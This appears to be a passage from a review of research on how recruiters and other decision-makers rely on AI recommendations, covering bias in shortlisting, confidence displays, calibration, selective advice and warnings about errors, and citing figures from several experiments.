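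Each participant considered four vacancies, either for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner or for low-paid ones such as housekeeper. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth applicant's CV was written for a different job. Participants who didn't choose the fifth applicant had to take two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

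Participants had no AI recommendations for the first vacancy. For the others, they saw simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the rates at which real language models had preferred white applicants or reversed those rates. In the severely biased version, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

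Without AI, participants chose mostly white applicants for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. The results for low-paid jobs were nearly as extreme. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. These figures exclude the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified fifth applicant, so participants were paying at least some attention in the remaining trials.

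The four main applicants were equally good, so following the AI never meant turning down a better one. A participant with no reason to prefer anyone could use the recommendation to break the tie. She couldn't have spotted the error from any single CV, because it lay in the pattern of recommendations. The analysis of 1,526 decisions therefore doesn't show that people accept nine in ten bad recommendations. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so nobody knows how many people would have accepted that recommendation.

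Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. They were much less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

### A bias test taken first

Some participants in the same experiment took an implicit association test before seeing any CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. In the test, which takes about five minutes, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate a racial group with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training.

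Taking the test first made participants about 13% more likely to select applicants who went against the stereotype. They chose Black and Hispanic applicants more often for well-paid jobs. In the comparison with Asian applicants, they showed a weaker preference for Asian applicants in low-paid jobs. The evidence is fairly thin because, although task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, none of the individual comparisons was significant.

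Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence on whether training can teach people to recognise a wrong score. The test contains no information about how models fail or which recommendations to doubt. Wilson and colleagues also found no significant change in how people responded to the AI's advice. The test seems to have shifted people's general preference between groups. If an AI already favours Black applicants for well-paid jobs, the same shift would lead people to follow its bias more closely. The researchers measured the effect within a single session of about 25 minutes, so it may not last until the next vacancy.

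### Correcting scores without seeing the pattern

Participants in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment had a better chance to catch the bias, because equally qualified applicants appeared on the same screen with different scores. The 260 participants were German speakers, mostly students and employees, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources. They reviewed eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job, and could change any score with a slider. For half the participants, the researchers had marked down applicants with Turkish names and photos by 10% compared with equally qualified Germans.

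Even when the researchers asked directly afterwards whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, fewer than half of the people who had seen biased scores said yes (54 of 130). Of the 130 who had seen fair scores, 15 also said yes.

Participants did slightly better when adjusting scores with the sliders. Those who saw biased scores made about a quarter more changes in total, and on average the changes worked against the bias. But the changes were uneven. In the management round, participants raised one Turkish applicant's score by 4.7 points on average and the other's by only 0.7. Those who made more changes were no more likely to report the bias. The researchers suggest that some people fixed individual scores that looked wrong without recognising that the errors all affected the same group. A recruiter who does this may help an individual applicant, but won't know there is a bias to report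 to the vendor.

### A visibly worse applicant

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) tested 694 French professionals who help screen applicants, about half of whom had three or more years' experience. Each read an advert for an HR manager and two short CVs. One CV matched the advert, while the other fell short on experience, education, languages and management skills. Some participants got no advice. Others got a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a start-up's matching software. Each source recommended the right applicant to some participants and the wrong one to others.

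With no advice, 35.8% of the professionals ranked the unsuitable applicant first. The share was 40% when the agency head recommended that applicant, a difference small enough to be chance, and 55.4% when the software made the recommendation. Yet the professionals said they trusted the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale.

Their trust also barely depended on whether the software was right. They rated its advice at about 6.6 out of 9 when it had recommended the better applicant and 6.5 when it had recommended the worse one. The published percentages imply that roughly 70% followed right advice and 55% followed wrong advice, which gives a d′ (sensitivity to whether the advice was right) of only about 0.4. Compared with no advice, right advice didn't measurably improve how people scored the two applicants, but wrong advice clearly harmed it.

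Automation bias is one explanation, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that participants may instead have assumed the software had detected something in the CVs that they had missed. That assumption is understandable for someone who sees one recommendation from an unfamiliar system and never learns how it turned out. But it means a recruiter can read both files, prefer the right person and then abandon that preference.

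### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found something close to the opposite. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Half worked in HR and chose whom to hire, and the other half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to.

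In the hiring version, the applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. The HR professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and earned money according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told each group which kind of AI it had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

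The Commission's own web pages describe the outcome differently. According to EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the professionals "largely ignored" the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness.

The paper shows that the two descriptions are compatible. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They were "just as likely to follow" the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed both weakly.

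The grades affected choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics, so "largely ignored" understates their influence. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those given the fair AI's recommendations did not, and those given the generic AI's recommendations favoured men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. Recommendations that people mostly disregard can therefore still change who gets hired if they consistently favour the same group.

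Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than by making their own choices, but those with an AI earned no more than those without. By the standard of predicting sums, participants relied too little on the AIs, even though part of the advice was discriminatory. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

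In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that they never found out whether decisions had been right, so they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own.

### Better AI, less effort

A more accurate AI can make people work less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. They had to judge candidates by their mathematical ability, and the CVs came from an international survey that had measured it, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone and others had an AI whose quality they knew. Those with a better AI spent less time and effort on each CV than those with a weaker one, and more often selected the recommended candidate automatically.

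Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. After seeing the AI's output, a recruiter can accept it or study the file. A correct decision gives her a payoff of 1, and studying the file reduces her payoff by C. If studying always reveals the truth, her payoff from studying is 1 − C, while her expected payoff from accepting equals the probability that the AI is right. She therefore studies the file only when that probability is below 1 − C.

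Suppose that C is 0.2. If the AI's output leaves the recruiter 75% sure, reading the file is worth 0.8 and accepting the recommendation is worth 0.75, so she reads the file and gets the decision right. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, accepting is worth 0.85, so she stops reading and gets 15 in 100 decisions wrong. Her choice is sensible given the effort that reading takes, but the employer gets worse decisions than it did with the less accurate AI. In practice, reading a file doesn't always reveal the right answer, though Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains when reading only improves accuracy.

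The experiment's accuracy results are much less convincing than its results on effort. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI, which was right in 85% of cases, were less accurate than those with the weaker one, which was right in 75%. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups is one percentage point. A measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account showed a barely significant difference.

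As Collins points out, the recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. They were right about 74% of the time, so they must have rejected correct recommendations in at least 10 of every 100 cases. The experiment is best known as evidence of blind reliance, but these recruiters also often overrode the AI when it was right. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, so nobody can tell whether its stated accuracy or the wording made recruiters relax.

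### What recruiters do at work

Real recruiters face many more applicants than any of these participants did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at this list or skip it and do their own search, and they skipped it for 37% of the vacancies.

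The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the proportion of available women whom recruiters contacted by the proportion of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the people at the top of the AI's lists, the ratio would have been 0.699. The actual ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they looked at it before searching.

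The recruiters who used the list didn't just approve it. The people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the top of the same lists, and their own searches afterwards had a ratio of 0.876. But this doesn't show that they had spotted errors. The search results hid names, photos and gender, and the ratio doesn't account for who was qualified for each job. The recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard a vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start.

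The balance varied a lot from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think workload is a plausible reason, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. It can't be the whole explanation, since the AI's own lists varied too. More consistently, the ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely. When they used the list, it was 0.734 among the people who appeared on their screens, 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. This suggests that time matters, but the study didn't test that directly.

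*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports how 22 recruiting professionals in the United States described their work with generative AI. Nearly all insisted that they made the decisions, but some of their accounts suggest otherwise. One said she didn't need to double-check the applicants her screening tool had filtered out. Another said that once an AI agent had approved applicants, she could "almost blindly move those 15%" to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the agent what to do.

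AI also influenced decisions before any applicant was scored, because some of the professionals used it to write the job criteria, interview questions and scoring rubrics. One team used an AI-written rubric with an irrelevant item that nobody had asked the candidates about. Their director said the team missed it because it was seventh on the list, rather than first or last. If a rubric is faulty, a recruiter who checks every score against it will still approve wrong scores.

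The professionals gave several reasons for relying on these tools. Their managers wanted them to use AI more, colleagues were filling jobs faster, and applicants were using AI to send far more applications, many of them irrelevant. Some recruiters had also grown suspicious of CVs that matched the advert too well, and relied on gut feeling instead. So the same recruiter may trust the software to remove applicants but still doubt someone it rates highly.

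Surati and colleagues interviewed only people who used generative AI in hiring and couldn't check whether any particular recommendation was wrong. Their interviews show how a wrong recommendation could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison of choices with and without advice:

| Study | Participants | Choice counted | Without advice | With advice |
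|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public | Majority white shortlist for a well-paid job | 49% | 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | Professionals who screen applicants | Unsuitable applicant ranked first | 36% | 55% when software recommended that applicant |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Applicant with the much better grade chosen | 50% expected by chance | About 55% |

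One likely reason for the gap is how much people think they already know. People choosing between four equally good applicants have little to go on except the recommendation. The two French CVs did differ, but more than a third of the professionals chose the wrong one even without advice, so many were probably unsure. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants changed scores less for the software job than for the management job. The researchers suggest that participants knew less about software work and so stayed closer to the score they were shown.

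The Commission's task was hard too, since age and income are weak predictors of how fast someone adds up numbers. But the professionals had just stated what kind of applicant they preferred, and the researchers had shown them those preferences in a table. They could also see every fact the AI had used and how it had graded each one. They may have felt well equipped to disagree, even though their own choices earned them less. If so, people defer on a difficult task only when they realise that it is difficult for them. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying one feature at a time.

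Time pressure probably makes people more likely to accept AI recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's model, a shortage of time raises C, the burden of studying a file. If C goes up from 0.2 to 0.3, the recruiter starts accepting recommendations she thinks are only 75% likely to be right. For someone with 200 applications, C includes the other files she won't get to. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four-minute limit, set to match the pace of real screening. None of these studies compared hurried recruiters with unhurried ones, so the size of the effect in hiring is unknown.

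Visible errors are also easier to correct, but only if the recruiter looks for them and trusts what she finds. Wilson's participants could not have found the error in any single CV. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants could find it by comparing applicants, and they partly corrected it. In the French experiment, anyone who checked the two CVs against the advert could see the error, but the software's advice still raised the share of wrong choices by about 20 percentage points.

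Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. It made no detectable difference in Wilson's experiment. Among the French professionals who received wrong advice from the software, those with more screening experience were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow it. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than novices when they used the better one. In ordinary screening work, recruiters seldom find out which recommendations were wrong, so years of it may teach them little about when to doubt the AI.

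All five experiments also showed participants every applicant, so they measured commission errors but not omission errors. In real screening, a ranking often determines which files a recruiter opens. Jobindex recruiters saw about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, a tiny fraction of the database. None of these studies counted how many good applicants recruiters missed because the software had ranked them too low. The Commission's sceptical professionals might do no better than anyone else at finding these applicants, because they can't disagree with grades they haven't seen.

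## How does showing the model's confidence change people's decisions?

When software shows a confidence level with its output, people follow high-confidence output more and low-confidence output less, but their decisions are often no more accurate than without it. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than hiring, such as guessing incomes, solving puzzles and diagnosing patients.

### What a confidence score can and can't do

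Suppose the payroll software makes a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 100 applicants. It marks 60 of them "90% sure" and the other 40 "60% sure", and both labels are accurate. The recruiter accepts the 60 confident recommendations without checking them, and 54 are right. She judges the other 40 applicants herself. If she gets 30 of those right, she makes 84 correct decisions. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have made 54 + 24 = 78.

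She gains those six decisions only because she can find information about the 40 doubtful applicants that the model didn't have. If their files are as hard for her as they were for the model, she gets 24 of the 40 right. Her total is then 78 correct decisions, the same as if she hadn't read the files.

In both cases, the recruiter misses the six confident errors because the high confidence on display leads her to think she can skip those files. One might be the applicant with an A who has never run a payroll, and another might be the supervisor whose twelve years of experience were recorded by the parser as two.

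An overconfident model makes this much worse. If only 42 of the 60 "90% sure" recommendations are right, she accepts 18 errors. She reads the other 40 files herself and gets 30 right, which brings her total to 72 correct decisions. If she had ignored the software and read all 100 files with the same 75% success rate, she would have made 75 correct decisions.

People seem to take an AI's confidence at face value at first. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants a brief animation of coloured dots and an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots. The colours were equal in number, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue to whether the experiment would count its answer as correct. In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers from an overconfident AI, compared with 48% from one whose confidence was better centred.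 Participants improved a great deal after seeing enough results, but recruiters seldom see the results of their decisions.

### Trust changed but accuracy didn't

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases they judged 40 more, each time giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the model's. Half the workers also saw a confidence score stated as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated.

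Showing workers the model's confidence score improved their decisions about when to trust it. When the model's confidence was above 80%, workers who saw the score chose its answer clearly more often than workers who didn't. Below 80%, there was little difference. Workers who didn't see the score trusted the model about equally at every level of confidence.

Yet the workers' final answers were no more accurate. When the model was confident, they had usually reached the same answer already, so they had few mistakes to correct by switching to its answer. When it was unsure, they were even less accurate than the model, so relying on their own judgement didn't help. In the same way, a recruiter could read 40 files that the model was unsure about and make no better decisions.

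Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them so. This made no detectable difference, but the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83% instead of 84%), so the workers' extra knowledge added little. A recruiter who can open a CV that the software misread has a far bigger advantage, and a confidence score might help her more, provided the software's confidence drops when it misreads something.

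Some of the workers couldn't see the model's answer when deciding whether to hand it a case. They too delegated more when its confidence was high. A recruiter does something similar when she filters out everyone below a B without reading the reasons.

### Would better calibration help?

The obvious remedy for an overconfident model is to correct its confidence scores. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when the scores are corrected. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw the model's original percentages, calibrated ones, or versions adjusted in other ways.

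Calibration alone barely changed how closely decisions followed the predictions. One likely reason is that the original model's confidence was already close to its accuracy. The average gap was about 9 percentage points for rain predictions and 6 for loan predictions, and calibration cut both to less than 1. Language models often have wider gaps, so calibrating them might have a larger effect.

What did change decisions was adjusting the percentages to fit how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the perceived probability w of a stated probability p:

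w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

They set γ to 0.71, which earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. With that value, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. The researchers therefore moved the calibrated percentages closer to 0% or 100%, so that the perceived number would be close to the true one. In both experiments, decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with the unadjusted calibrated percentages.

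This is a doubtful example for hiring software to follow. The researchers measured how closely people followed the model, not how often their decisions were right, so the result is encouraging only where the model's predictions are good. The adjusted display also deliberately overstates the model's confidence. The better a recruiter has learned that "90% sure" should mean right 90 times in 100, the more the display would mislead her.

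Although their decisions changed, participants' ratings of how much they trusted the model didn't differ significantly between the original, calibrated and adjusted percentages.

### Confidence spreads from the model to the person

A confidence display can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 online participants the same kind of income task in three rounds of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second, and stated their confidence in each of their answers. The AI was right in 80% of cases and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

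In the second round, participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's. In the third, it was still closer to the AI's than at the start, even though the AI was no longer present. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the reassurance of having help doesn't fully explain the shift. The shift occurred even among participants who only watched the AI make decisions.

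The AI's confidence was appropriate for its own accuracy but too high for most of the people whose confidence moved towards it. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and those in this group whose confidence was closest to the AI's were the worst calibrated. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation disappeared in the later rounds.

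Displaying a good model's confidence to encourage people to rely on it could also make them rely on it too little. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy least well rejected more of its correct advice and made fewer correct final decisions. Li and colleagues think these people had become surer of their own answers without getting better at the task.

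The drift in participants' confidence was weaker when they learned after each case whether they had been right, feedback that recruiters rarely get. But every participant worked with the AI in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence on confidence from any effect of 40 cases of practice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect from case to case. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

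### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes an applicant's file doesn't contain enough information for a decision, and the best response is to say so and phone her. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that having an AI's answer available makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and in one experiment they wrote the wrong answers in advance. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

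In a third experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People who were paid for right answers and fined for wrong ones consulted the AI less and got 17% right, which was still only about half of what people with the same incentives got right without AI.

A plausible AI answer had this effect even without a confidence score, and even when people hadn't asked for it. When the answer appeared automatically, as a grade does in hiring software, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it.

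The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general. Participants had no way of knowing this, and someone who believes that an AI is usually right has good reason to prefer its answer to none. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to hiring. A recruiter who would have marked an applicant "unclear, call her" may see a C and decide without calling. No one has tested whether grades make recruiters call less often.

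### When the software withholds its advice

Designers can also have the model give no grade when it is unsure. The recruiter then has nothing to defer to and must read the file. Whether this works depends partly on how recruiters treat the grades they still get.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. For the others, the AI showed "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle, and the instructions had explained that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. The researchers then compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

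The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-described experts also found the selective AI less tiring, which may be why they accepted its advice more often.

Recruiters probably resemble the first group, since most consider themselves good judges of applicants. They might pay more attention to a tool that sometimes withholds its advice. But the AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. In hiring, some of the grades a tool did give would be confident but wrong, and recruiters who had become more receptive might accept more of those too.

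*An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task*, a registered research plan, describes a closer test. Participants play a small hiring game with an algorithm that withholds some of its recommendations, and the researchers examine whether people use the remaining ones well.

### An outside estimate of reliability

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 72 physicians already trained in using AI. That training isn't enough by itself. In an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong AI advice lowered the scores of doctors with such training by 14 percentage points.

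Each physician in the new trial worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had put there deliberately. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, at the top of the panel
- a percentage and a traffic light showing how reliable this particular recommendation was likely to be

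Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light's colour depended on the average of three models' confidence ratings for each recommendation. GPT-5.1, the ChatGPT model that had given the advice, rated it along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

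A model that has misunderstood a case usually bases its confidence on the same misunderstanding, so an outside rating can differ from its own. Suppose the payroll software mistakes an applicant's experience of using payslips for experience of running a payroll, and is 95% sure that she is suitable. Two other models read her CV correctly and put the chance that the recommendation is right at 60% and 55%. If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, the three models' average of 70% turns the light red, whereas the first model's 95% alone would have turned it orange. Leaving out the first model would have lowered the average to 57.5%, giving an even clearer warning.

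This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If all three receive the same garbled text from the parser, they may all give high-confidence scores based on a payroll supervisor having two years' experience instead of twelve. They may also share a bias, such as the one towards applicants who never hedge. In either case, their agreement would falsely reassure recruiters, and a green light would add to that reassurance.

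The trial doesn't show which cue helped, because the physicians got both or neither. It also doesn't show whether they became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or just more careful with all of them. Half the recommendations were wrong, so general caution would have helped here even if it wouldn't with a more accurate tool.

The benchmark figure would be hard to copy in hiring because few hiring cases have an accepted answer, whereas medical test cases do. The closest substitute is probably a score on constructed pairs of CVs like those of Castleman and colleagues, but calling it "accuracy" would lead recruiters to expect too much of it.

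### Percentages, colours and words

Few experiments directly compare ways of displaying confidence. Two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) come close. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly in both. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its probability for each option or an explanation.

The first used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern, with 20 participants in each group. Seeing the AI's answer more than doubled accuracy, from 25% to between 54% and 61%, but no display was significantly better than the bare answer. The second used logic questions from an American law school admission test, again with 20 people per group:

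| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing people the probabilities seems to have worked like the course that only made a recruiter more suspicious. People corrected more of the AI's errors but followed less of its good advice, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The groups were small, so this result could also be due to chance.

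On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped much more, probably because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to find the faulty step in an argument. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's explanations corrected only 16% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Explanations of an applicant's grade fall between the two, because a recruiter can check "has run a payroll for 3,000 staff" against the CV, but not "would thrive in a fast-moving team".

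People also didn't use all the useful information in the probabilities. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues later devised a rule that took the AI's answer when its top choice was much more probable than its second, and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw those probabilities. A rule devised afterwards tends to do better on the original cases than on new ones, but the gap suggests participants struggled to turn a percentage into a decision.

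Other studies of wording are consistent with the law-test results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, the displayed confidence barely predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, like "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance when people looked up information.

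The evidence on colour is thinner. The physicians saw a traffic light together with a percentage and a benchmark, so the separate effect of colour is unknown. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus et al. used darker shades for higher confidence, but compared them with no confidence display, not with a number. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies such as "8 times out of 10" because earlier research had found them easier to understand than probabilities, but didn't test them against percentages.

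### What recruiters might make of these displays

Only one of these experiments with results used a hiring task. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, asked 750 online participants to act as recruiters and decide which graduates to invite to an interview. The participants saw each graduate's grades, work experience and test score, and a prediction from a model that was right 83% of the time. One group saw the prediction as a "probability of success", such as 80%. Another saw the same prediction as a 20% "probability of failure", and a third saw both.

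The wording made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the model. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about each graduate drew attention away from it. This result is only mildly reassuring for employers who worry about wording. Fewer than half the participants passed both attention checks, although the result was the same among those who did. The experiment also counted agreement regardless of whether the model was right, and every participant saw a probability, so it can't show how adding one affects decisions.

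The remaining hiring evidence comes from a discussion rather than an experiment. Nair and colleagues, who had estimated how uncertain an applicant's rank was, showed a prototype to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. It listed the applicants with the best expected ranks in one table and those with the most uncertain ranks in another. The group liked the idea, but one participant pointed out that recruiters might blame the applicant for the model's uncertainty, so Nair and colleagues considered merging the two tables. One conclusion of the discussion was that recruiters would probably need training to use such a tool.

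That misreading could harm the army paymaster. The model's confidence in his score is low because its training data included few careers like his, but "low confidence" beside his name sounds like doubt about his ability. A traffic light could be even more confusing. If he has a D and a red light, the red means the D may be wrong and someone should read his file, but a recruiter in a hurry would probably take it as a second reason to reject him.

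## Does it help to tell people that the score can be wrong?

Warnings make some people check more and feel better about their decisions, but there is no good evidence that they lead recruiters to choose better applicants. The most relevant experiment found no improvement, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. In tests outside hiring, people who learn about a system's errors often just become warier of all its output.

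A warning that appears beside every score can't show which scores are wrong. It helps only if it makes the recruiter look at something she would have skipped and what she finds changes her decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on wrong answers from chatbots, separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). The payroll recruiter could doubt a grade but never open the file, or open the file and overlook the missing qualification. Most experimenters record only reliance, so they can't tell where a warning failed. The hiring experiment is more informative because its software also logged what people opened.

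### The closest test in hiring

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people at the University of Graz to imagine that they worked in HR. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and ten of the 93 had some HR experience. Each participant filled two vacancies, for a head of marketing and the manager of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes per vacancy to choose five of ten applicants. The researchers had designed five of the ten to be better than the rest.

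A dashboard listed the applicants with an assessment of each. For each applicant, participants could also open a profile, more detailed pages, and a transcript of a chatbot interview about the applicant's personality. The researchers planted three errors per vacancy. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the profiles.

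Everyone read a printed description of the dashboard, and one group read nothing else. The warned group also read how the AI had calculated the assessments, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group instead read about the EU's data protection law, which gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

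The display varied too. Some participants saw a single match score as a percentage, and the rest saw ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages opened, first vacancy | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second vacancy | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
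| Right choices out of 5, first vacancy | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of 5, second vacancy | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the first vacancy, the warned group opened almost twice as many detail pages as the basic group. They did not choose significantly more of the right applicants for either vacancy.

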